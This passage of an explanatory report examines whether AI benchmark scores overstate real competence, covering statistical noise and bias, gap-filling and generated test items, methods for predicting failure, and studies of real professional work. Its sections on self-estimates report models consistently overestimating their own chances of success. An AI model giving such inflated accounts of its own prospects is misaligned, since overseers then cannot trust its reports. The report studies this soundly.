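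Training also takes more computation as tasks get longer. He and colleagues allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens for tasks of length 5 to 10 and 16,384 for lengths of 21 to 30. Correct answers also become rarer. At a 64% success rate, a model needs an average of 1.6 attempts per correct answer, but at 0.5% it needs 200. A warm-up on easier or partly correct examples can save some of this computation. When Shin and colleagues trained a model to write Python programs that combine three functions, it reached 55.6% accuracy with a warm-up, using half the tokens that reinforcement learning alone needed to reach 54.3%.

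Joining existing problems requires no new answer keys, because the known answers to the originals make the pairs easy to check. A set of 1,000 problems has almost a million ordered pairs. Models can also easily write their own examples, but many can be wrong. In the first round of Shin and colleagues' work, 45% to 65% of the answers their models assembled to questions requiring several facts were correct, depending on model size.

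For open-ended tasks, checking the training examples may take the most work. In one example that Wei and colleagues published, the task is to find the dimensions of a storage vault with a volume of 160 and write code to save them. The answer solves the equations correctly but rounds the dimensions to 8, 14.63 and 1.37, which gives a volume of about 160.34. Its code rejects any volume that differs from 160 by more than 0.01, so it would always stop with an error. The explanation reads well, and a reviewer would probably have to run the code or redo the arithmetic to notice the mistake.

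## Does more evaluation data reveal the gap?

Evaluators can also add test data by rerunning the same items, writing more items of the same kind, or writing items at the levels of difficulty or complexity that the benchmark leaves out. The first two make a score more precise, but only the third can reveal failures at the missing levels.

### Noise and bias

Part of any score is chance, because another sample of similar items would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures this noise. For items with a right or wrong answer, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

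SE = √(s(1 − s) / n),

where s is the score and n is the number of items. In about 95% of samples, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy on items of that kind.

Bias is an error in one direction that more data of the same kind does not reduce. For example, if a model solves 90% of items like those in a benchmark but only 60% of the harder target tasks, adding more such items to the benchmark will not reveal the gap.

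| | 200 items | 20,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 90% | 90% |
| Standard error | 2.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 95% interval | 85.8% to 94.2% | 89.6% to 90.4% |
| Overstatement on the target tasks | 30 points | 30 points |

Testing on a hundred times as many items makes the standard error ten times smaller but doesn't reduce the overstatement. The larger benchmark could mislead people more, because its narrower confidence interval looks like strong evidence.

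Thirty items at the level of the target tasks would be far more useful. Their score would have a standard error of 8.9 points, which is imprecise, but a result near 60% would clearly rule out 90%. Evaluators would have to report these items separately, because adding them to the original 200 would lower the overall score only from 90% to 86%.

#### What reruns can do

Rerunning a benchmark doesn't even remove all of the noise. Miller splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

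Var = (V<sub>items</sub> + V<sub>runs</sub> / K) / n.

V<sub>items</sub> measures how much the model's success rate varies from item to item, and V<sub>runs</sub> measures how much its result on the same item varies from run to run. K is the number of runs, so adding runs shrinks only V<sub>runs</sub> / K.

If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 200 items, enough reruns can make its score as precise as needed. Reruns add no precision if the model instead scores 90% by always solving the same 180 items and failing the other 20. In Miller's intermediate example, success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across items. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the score's variance by a third and six cut it by five-ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

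In practice, a few runs can be enough. *L2-Bench* (2026) ran each of its 1,000 tasks in second-language education three times. Differences between tasks then made up 85% to 92% of the remaining variance, so unlimited further runs would have lowered the standard error by at most 8%. How much reruns help depends on the task. NIST examined two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on logical fallacies and one on small tables, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were less consistent on individual questions about fallacies, so reruns would help more on that task.

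Reruns are more valuable for comparing two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends comparing them item by item. The same items tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the variation between items cancels out of the difference in their scores. Most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs, which averaging many runs can remove. On HumanEval's 164 items, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points for a comparison of their single-run totals to be statistically significant. Comparing them item by item and averaging many runs reduces that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. This lets developers detect small improvements, but only on short programming tasks like those in HumanEval.

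Extra items can also add less precision when they are related to each other. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of one result rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which is about the standard error that 1,000 unrelated questions would give. Enlarging a benchmark by rewording existing items can cause the same problem.

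### Filling gaps between existing items

Sun and colleagues, who proved that reruns can't reliably expose a change inside a coverage gap, built BenchFill to write items for such gaps. It works as follows:

1. Choose a large gap and set a target difficulty halfway between the items on either side of it.
2. Take the four items closest to the target and have a language model write four new versions of each. The prompt includes the target and up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties.
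3. Have another language model check the answers, and discard any version with a wrong one.
4. Give the remaining versions to models of known ability, and estimate each version's difficulty from their results.
5. Repeat for up to eight rounds, starting each time from the items now closest to the target.
6. Keep the version closest to the target, and have at least three human experts check it.

The estimate in step 4 uses the one-parameter model of item response theory. Suppose model *j* has ability θ<sub>j</sub> and solves a new item in c<sub>j</sub> of K<sub>j</sub> attempts. The best estimate of the item's difficulty is the value of b at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number:

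Σ K<sub>j</sub> / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>j</sub> − b)</sup>) = Σ c<sub>j</sub>.

For example, suppose three models with abilities 0, 2 and 4 each try an item ten times and get 15 answers right in total. The item's estimated difficulty is 2, because at that difficulty the formula predicts 1.2, 5 and 8.8 correct answers, which add up to 15. Asking the item's writer how hard it is would take less work but be less reliable, as NIST found for the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond.

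Sun and colleagues used BenchFill to add three items to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by an average of 32.7%. A simpler method, which rewrote randomly chosen items the same number of times, reduced it by 17.5%. Placing each item exactly in the middle of the largest remaining gap would have reduced it by 35.1%. This ideal reduction is well below 50% because once an item splits a large gap, the next-largest gap becomes one of the three largest. All 24 new items passed the human review.

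The researchers then tested whether a new item could reveal a change in a model. They fine-tuned three models to improve near a gap in one of the AIME benchmarks and gave each model 32 attempts at every item before and after fine-tuning. The improvement was not significant for any of the models on the original 30 items, but it was significant for all three when one BenchFill item was added.

Most of that improvement was on the added item. The published averages imply that after training, the three models solved it 23, 27 and 32 more times in 32 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B went from never solving it to always solving it, but gained only two correct answers in 960 attempts at the other items. A general improvement would rarely have such a complete effect on an item of that difficulty, so the fine-tuning examples may have closely resembled the new item. The experiment shows that one well-placed item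 can detect a change, but it probably makes detection look easier than it usually is.

The new items can also be very similar to the old ones. In one original problem, the solver must find how many white rooks fit on an 8×8 chessboard with six black rooks if rooks may attack only the opposite color. The BenchFill version uses a 9×9 board and seven black rooks. Its estimated difficulty of 0.886 nearly matches the target of 0.885, but the new problem adds little evidence about other kinds of problems at that difficulty.

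BenchFill fills gaps only within a benchmark's existing difficulty range, because every target lies between two existing items. Aiming above the hardest item would cause trouble in step 4. If every model fails every attempt at an item, its estimated difficulty has no upper limit, because a higher value always explains the failures slightly better. Evaluators would learn that the item is very hard for these models, but not how hard.

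### Generating items of any complexity

Evaluators can avoid this problem by increasing something they can count, such as the number of steps, instead of targeting an estimated difficulty. The generator behind the Deep Reasoning Dataset did this for paths through networks. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to 44 tasks, from adding lists of numbers to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi.

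Each task has a generator that produces a new problem from a random seed and size settings, such as the number of empty cells in a Sudoku. A conventional program then solves the problem and lists every valid solution, so that a model gets credit for any of them. Because the problems are new, a model can't score well by recalling leaked answers.

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models. GPT-5, whose results include runs with tools, scored 97.3% on the easy tasks and 71.7% on the hard ones. The open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 93.3% and 59.4%. The easy and hard groups contain different tasks, so these declines don't show how scores change as a single task becomes more complex. Changing the size of a single puzzle gives more direct evidence. Models solved 80% to 90% of 4×4 Sudoku puzzles but less than 10% of 9×9 ones. Most open models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks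 but not with six or more, so a test that stopped at five disks would have missed the failure.

But as with River Crossing, larger problems aren't always harder. In cryptarithmetic, where a solver replaces letters with digits to make a sum correct, GPT-OSS improved from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words grew longer. Longer words may supply more clues about each letter. Evaluators therefore need to check that increasing a problem's size makes it harder before they treat the largest problems as the most demanding.

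BeyondBench also leaves out problems whose solutions would exceed a model's output limit, and its generators shrink a problem until the solution fits. A model that can write 32,000 tokens gets Tower of Hanoi puzzles with at most eight disks. This avoids the objection that a model failed only because it ran out of space. But models with different limits may get different problems, and the score does not cover target tasks that a model would fail because of its limit.

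Srivastava and colleagues also argue that older benchmarks overstate reasoning ability, because models that score above 90% on tests like GSM8K score only about 50% on newly generated problems. But they compare grade-school word problems with hard logic puzzles. The harder tasks alone could explain the lower scores, even if no GSM8K answers had leaked into the training data.

*AlgoBench* (2026) applies the same approach to programming. It contains 598 automatically generated variants of algorithmic problems, each with a reference solution and a slow program that checks answers by brute force. The seven models tested sometimes reused the solution to a familiar problem when the variant required a different one.

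Generated tests let evaluators produce as many new items as they want, including items well beyond the range of an older benchmark. Their main weakness is that a program has to be able to compute or check the answers. That works for Sudoku and many programming problems, but no program can write a thousand new legal disputes along with the correct rulings. Developers can also train on a public generator's output. Srivastava and colleagues consider this legitimate if the model learns a general method, but a high score would then be weaker evidence about tasks the generator doesn't cover.

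### Whether hard items are too scarce

People have to write the harder items when no program can supply the answers, and those items can quickly become too easy for models. METR, for example, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR re-estimated this length for 14 models on a revised set of tasks. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the post reports that the estimated pace of progress rose considerably.

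By the time of METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the revised set was nearly saturated and METR needed longer tasks. Because few tasks were hard enough for the best models, the estimates also depended more on how METR analyzed the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

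Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that replacing such items will become ever more expensive. They model how informative an item is as

d = φ(θ − c) · (1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z measures how far developers have already trained on the item or aimed at it. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability, so an item that every model solves, or that none does, is of little use for telling models apart. As models improve, only harder items remain informative. Esposito and Zhang argue that few people can write these, because the work takes deep professional knowledge, an understanding of how models fail, and the judgment to settle questions on which experts disagree. Ten thousand ordinary annotators, they say, can't replace a hundred such experts. They also expect companies to spend too little on good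 items, since the whole field benefits but only the producer pays.

They claim that harder items cost more and that the cost rises faster and faster with difficulty. The accelerating rise is an assumption of their model. The supporting evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation and so has an interest in experts being seen as scarce. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

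The difference is evidence that harder work pays more, but for someone whose main job pays $100 an hour, a 28-point difference is only $28 more an hour. The cost of a benchmark item also depends on how many hours it takes to write, how many drafts are flawed and how many experts review it, and the pay data covers none of this. Comparing only the hardest and easiest quarters can't show whether costs rise faster as items get harder. Showing that would require the cost per usable item at three or more levels of difficulty.

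BenchFill and the generated tests show that some new items can be made with little expert writing. But BenchFill's items are in a difficulty range that existing models can already partly solve, and the generators work only for questions with computable answers. Neither is good evidence against a shortage of hard items in law or medicine, where Esposito and Zhang's argument is most plausible.

Evaluators who want to know whether a score overstates competence may not need such finely targeted items. An item that every model fails can't rank the models, but it reveals a task they can't do, provided experts have confirmed that the question is sound and the answer correct. Complexity can also be easier to add than difficulty, because joining tasks with known answers into a chain takes no rare expertise. The chain can reveal failures that the separate tasks miss, as the harness experiments showed.

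Benchmarks made of expensive items will probably stay small, so noise is a problem again. Wang notes that many leading tests of agents have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and one has fewer than 100. Once models solve some of the tasks and fail others, the usual standard error applies, even if the tasks are very hard. People may accept small benchmarks because nobody solves a very hard task by guessing, and a single success can be convincing if the task is a famous open problem. Human interviewers learn a lot from a few hard questions because they examine how the candidate reached each answer. Most benchmarks record only whether the model passed, even after hours of work, and Wang suggests that small, hard benchmarks will need to extract more information from every attempt.

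## Can failure on harder tasks be predicted without testing them?

Hard items are expensive to write, and some target tasks take a model hours to attempt, so it would help to predict failures from information that is easier to get. Researchers have tried three sources: statistical patterns in earlier results, how a model solves easy items, and the model's own estimate of its chances.

### Putting benchmarks on a common scale

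Sun and colleagues' measures place every benchmark's hardest item at 1, which makes it impossible to compare the upper limits of two benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula resembles the one from item response theory but describes a whole benchmark instead of one item. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

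score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)</sup>),

where C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α<sub>b</sub> measures how quickly scores rise with capability. The slope is gentler when a benchmark's items vary more in difficulty.

The data contain 1,324 scores, which cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Benchmarks can still be compared through the models that took several of them. If one model took both an easy and a hard benchmark, its scores show how much the two differ in difficulty. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to zero. On the resulting scale, GPT-4o's capability is 1.77 and GPT-5's is 2.65. For a benchmark with difficulty 2.65 and slope 3, the formula predicts a score of 50% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4o.

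For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. That figure measures fit to the scores used to build the scale, so it probably overstates how well the formula would predict new ones. A single capability number also can't show that a model is stronger at some kinds of task than others. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

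Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where even a large change in difficulty barely changes the score. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

An invented example shows how sensitive such estimates can be. Suppose two models, 0.2 units apart in capability, have tried a new benchmark of 200 items. The weaker one solved 2 items. The slope and difficulty then depend heavily on how many the stronger one solved:

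| Items solved by the stronger model | Benchmark difficulty above that model's capability | Time until a model scores 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 units | 3.7 years |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The last column assumes that the best models keep improving by 0.55 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found. The difference between 3 and 6 solved items could easily be due to chance. Results from more models would help, but not much if they all scored close to zero.

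The rate of improvement can change too. Ho and colleagues calculated that someone who extended the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the best models of the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. They chose that date as a worst case.

The common scale can help predict which models will fail on a hard benchmark once a few models have tried it, but it can't place a task that no model has attempted.

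### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe a way to rate tasks before any model attempts them. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, each with levels from 0 to "5+". As a rule of thumb, each additional level means about a tenth as many people could solve the task. GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with human ratings, but the human raters were five of the paper's authors, and nobody checked the tenfold rule against real test-takers.

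A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it solves half the items, counting only items with no higher demand on another scale. For example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical problem has demands of 0 to 2 on those scales. It scored 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad mathematics problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. Comparing the two benchmarks' demands suggests such a drop, which the GSM8K score alone does not.

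One of the scales, volume, covers tasks that combine many simple parts, such as ten easy additions in one question. It helps distinguish tasks that are hard because they are long, as the horizon formula describes, from tasks that need deeper reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each of 15 models to predict the model's results on individual items. The strongest model was OpenAI's o1. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which groups items by their ratings and uses a group's success rate in the training data as its prediction for similar items. The table shows how accurate the forests were on items left out of the training data. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen item the model got right received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen item it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average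 gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Items to predict | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question did as well as the predictor based on demand ratings on familiar tasks. But its ranking accuracy fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and its performance dropped more than the ratings-based predictor's on new benchmarks. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues compare their approach with methods that infer abilities from the scores of many models. Those methods give estimates that depend on which models are in the data, whereas estimating ability from demand ratings requires only one model's results.

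These results are good evidence that the ratings carry over to new subjects and formats, but not that they carry over to higher levels of demand, because the benchmarks left out of training differed in content and were not chosen to be harder. A random forest also can't extrapolate. If the most demanding training items are at level 5, it predicts about the same success rate for an item that would belong at level 8 as for a level 5 item. The rubrics would not separate those two items either, since both would be rated "5+".

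Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had very few good items at level 5 or above. The best models still solved many of them, so some estimated abilities are higher than 5 "just by extrapolation". The curves behind those estimates include an artificial data point that sets success to zero at level 20 and has half of the total weight in the fit. How quickly a curve falls after level 5 therefore depends partly on that point.

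### Clues in the solutions to easy items

When two models solve the same item, one may go straight to the answer while the other tries several wrong approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups, tested whether such differences predict results on harder items.

The researchers recreated saturation using older results. For each half-year, they used the models from the previous half-year as references and split the items of several benchmarks into two sets. The easy set contained every item that all three of the best reference models had solved. The remaining items formed the harder test, and the researchers used item response theory to measure each model's ability from its results on them. The prediction methods were given only transcripts of correct solutions to easy items, so they could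 not use the number of mistakes a model made.

The best method was pairwise comparison, in which a language model acts as a judge. It reads two models' solutions and decides which one shows more capability. The known abilities of the reference models then turn these judgments into a prediction for the new model. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared errors were:

| Field | Baseline | Pairwise comparison |
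|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Overall, the error fell about fivefold. In the original units, a typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. If those units match the one-parameter formula, an error of 0.5 would mean predicting a 38% or 62% chance of success on an item when the true chance is 50%. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Scoring each solution separately, measuring features such as length, and comparing numerical summaries of the text all left average errors between 0.86 and 1.01.

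The baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, ignoring the usual progress between half-years. Adding the average past improvement would probably have reduced the baseline's error, so the fivefold figure likely overstates how much the transcripts contribute.

Other results suggest that the judges detected real differences between models. Their errors did not grow when a new model was much better than the strongest reference model, but the other methods' errors did. Hiding the models' written reasoning more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science, which is a practical problem because companies often keep this reasoning private. Even without the reasoning, pairwise comparison beat the baseline in coding for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

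#### The failure in early 2025

The method badly underestimated the first reasoning models. The researchers calibrated the judges on models from late 2024 and had them predict the mathematical ability of eight models from early 2025. The average squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, all of which did better than predicted, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Under the one-parameter formula, a judge would have predicted a success rate of 5% to 11% on items these models solved half the time.

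Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error to 3.37, although the difference could be chance with so few models. The unfamiliar style of the reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation. Solving an easy problem correctly apparently no longer indicated the same level of ability on hard ones. Pairwise comparison also failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-year periods tested in mathematics and science, so early 2025 was not its only bad period.

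The method predicts a model's overall ability on a set of harder items. Predicting success on a particular new task would also require knowing that task's difficulty.

### Models' estimates of their own success

The simplest way to predict whether a model will fail is to ask it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before they attempted any. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

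Experience of failure helped only some of the models. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. They chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving. After seeing the outcomes of the contracts they had accepted, all models still estimated their average chance of success at above 50%. But the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and earned much more. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so most of the bad decisions came from overestimating their chances.

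#### Whether harder tasks make it worse

Overestimation grows with difficulty whenever a model's estimate of its own accuracy falls more slowly than its actual accuracy. If a model always estimates its chance of success at 80%, the estimate is 10 points too low on tasks it solves 90% of the time and 50 points too high on tasks it solves 30% of the time.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models went from underconfident to overconfident as a test got harder. The test had four levels of difficulty, with harder levels requiring answers to be within fewer years of the true value. With a margin of 20 years, models gave themselves an 80.5% chance of being right and were right 92.0% of the time.

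The change can be small. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models for estimates before they started tasks in a computer's command line, such as configuring a server. They used two benchmarks, the second of which was harder for all three models:

| Model | Success on TBLite | Overestimate | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
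| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points from TBLite to Terminal-Bench 2.1, and its average estimate of its own success fell by about 22 points. Subtracting each model's overestimate on TBLite from its estimates on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would have predicted its average success rate there to within about 3 points. This is encouraging for self-estimates, but TBLite also contains some very hard tasks, so Terminal-Bench 2.1 was not far outside its range of difficulty.

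Predictions can be accurate on average and still be far off on single tasks. For one task from the harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each estimated an 88% chance of solving it. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

#### Estimates during and after a task

A model has more information once it has started a task, but this doesn't reliably improve its estimate of whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues had ten models update their estimates after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail.

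*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger code changes. A second copy of the model made the estimates, looking at the work 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through and again when the code was finished.

| Model | 25% through | 50% | 75% | Finished code | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
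| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell during the work, unlike that of the Sonnet models in the earlier study. This may be because Kaddour and colleagues told the second copy to look for signs of confusion. The decline was little help in spotting failures, since confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. *Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise found that confidence early in a long task only weakly predicted failure. Average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of runs succeeded.

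Seeing finished code seems to give false reassurance. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished code, with ranking accuracies of 0.53 to 0.64 versus 0.51 to 0.58. The differences were within the margin of error, but they favored the earlier estimates for all three models. In one case, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the model might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer raised it to 82% after seeing plausible code, but the code failed.

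Asking the reviewer to find bugs reduced the overestimates by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally, so it didn't help tell them apart. A statistical correction of the ordinary estimates removed nearly all of the average error for this model, but calculating it requires results from similar tasks, which don't exist for an untested range.

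#### Whether newer models do better

Barkan and colleagues found no general improvement in newer or larger models. Claude models were an exception on the short Python tasks, where successive versions were less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they could solve. On the multi-step tasks, reasoning models did no better than the others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that reasoning models' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, but on questions they answered in a single response.

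In the command-line study, the strongest model was also the least overconfident, but the study compared only three models, so this is weak evidence of a trend. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### What each method assumes about harder tasks

Each method carries some relationship from tested tasks over to untested ones, and fails if that relationship changes.

| Method | Information needed about the harder tasks | What has to stay the same | Where it has gone wrong |
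|---|---|---|---|
| Common scale | Scores from a few models | One capability number and one shape of curve describe every benchmark | Difficulty of benchmarks that nearly all models fail; specialized models |
| Demand ratings | The text of each task | A demand affects success in the same way at higher levels | Not tested above level 5 |
| Solved transcripts | A set of harder items with known difficulties | The way a model solves easy items indicates the same ability as in earlier models | The first reasoning models |
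| Self-estimates | A description of each task | The model overestimates itself by the same amount | Models that give high estimates for almost everything |

Gemini 3 Pro is an extreme example of the last problem. Before starting the SWE-bench Pro tasks, it estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, so its estimates could barely differ between easy tasks and hard ones.

Demand ratings and self-estimates are the most practical ways to predict failure on a task that no model has tried. They could be combined, for instance by checking whether a model's overestimate grows with the rated demands of a task. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for this check. In 87% of cases, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed before work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

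When reasoning models arrived, the extended trend and the transcript judges both underestimated new models. Methods based on earlier models can therefore err in the same direction, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

None of the studies tested whether its method could predict an abrupt collapse within one kind of task, such as the collapse on path problems. A curve fitted to the near-perfect scores at low lookaheads would probably have missed that collapse. Correct solutions might contain earlier warning signs, such as links that a model overlooked at first and then found. A judge could look for these, but only if the model's reasoning is visible.

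## Do benchmark scores overstate what models do in real work?

Real work is more complex than most benchmarks, its instructions are often incomplete, and a person usually decides whether the result is good enough. In software projects, researchers can measure the effect of that human judgment separately, because tests and people can assess the same code.

### Code that passes tests but that people reject

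SWE-bench Verified counts a code change as correct if it passes the project's tests. In practice, one of the people who maintain the project also reads the change and decides whether to add it. METR paid four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and all but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

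They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so some rejections must reflect changed standards or differences in taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues. The maintainers would have accepted the models' changes on about 21%, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. The adjusted gap between the two rates is 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

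The two figures differ because the tests check less than a maintainer does. A coverage gap can't explain the difference, since both figures concern the same issues. But the result doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a change after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

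The gap may be different for current models, which do much better on the benchmark. METR found that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results. When it counted only models that were state of the art at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing.

### Projects that take experts days or weeks

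The human-written changes in METR's sample averaged only 17 lines. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects much longer tasks from more than 250 professionals, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into a race in another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colors. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and about 90% are private so that developers can't train on them.

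An agent works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use. A program then usually checks the result against the expert's own. In June 2026, the best system was GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding. It fully solved 24.0% of the 152 tasks in the main test. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, solved 22.0%. The designers also gave partial credit and grouped the tasks into three tiers, with a few tasks in more than one:

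| Tier | Tasks | Fully solved by GPT-5.5 in Codex | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The same system scores 82% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench but solved 23.3% of the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that run on Linux and suit command-line agents. Someone who took the 82% as a measure of general competence at computer work would have expected a much higher score on those tasks.

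When the designers sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, about three quarters involved misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, so small errors accumulating over a long task don't seem to be the main problem. Agents often improvised a script instead of using the specialized software the job called for. A benchmark of short coding tasks would have given little warning of this, even if it had covered every level of difficulty.

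Some features of the test make the results look worse. The hardest tier consists of tasks that most agents fail, so its pass rates are near zero partly by definition. To pass, an agent's output also has to match one expert's result within set tolerances. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human-written changes, which suggests a second expert would not always pass either. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since June, so the best systems can probably now solve more than a quarter of the tasks.

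#### Which jobs benchmarks cover

To find out how much professional work earlier benchmarks had tested, Sun, Han and colleagues mapped 16 of them onto their 55 fields, with a language model's help. Thirteen fields did not appear in any of the 16. The table shows some of the results:

| Benchmark | Fields covered, out of 55 | Kind of task | Time a task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26 | Exam questions | Seconds |
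| GDPval | 16 | Work products from major occupations | Hours to days |
| Remote Labor Index | 14 | Freelance projects | Hours to days |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6 | Command-line tasks | Minutes to hours |
| SWE-bench | 5 | Code changes | Minutes to hours |

A field counts as covered even if a benchmark tests it only with short questions. MMLU has the widest coverage in the table, but its questions take seconds to answer, so it provides no evidence about whether a model can do a week of work in any of its 26 fields. The people who chose the 55 fields also built their own benchmark to cover all of them. They left out sectors whose main work isn't digital, so benchmarks cover less of the whole economy than these figures suggest.

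### Everyday requests in a cluttered workspace

Shorter tasks can be messy too. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on common patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. A typical task has a 43-word request and 188 files, including old emails, calendars and receipts, some of which contradict each other. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement, and half of the tasks that an AI judge grades have eight or more requirements.

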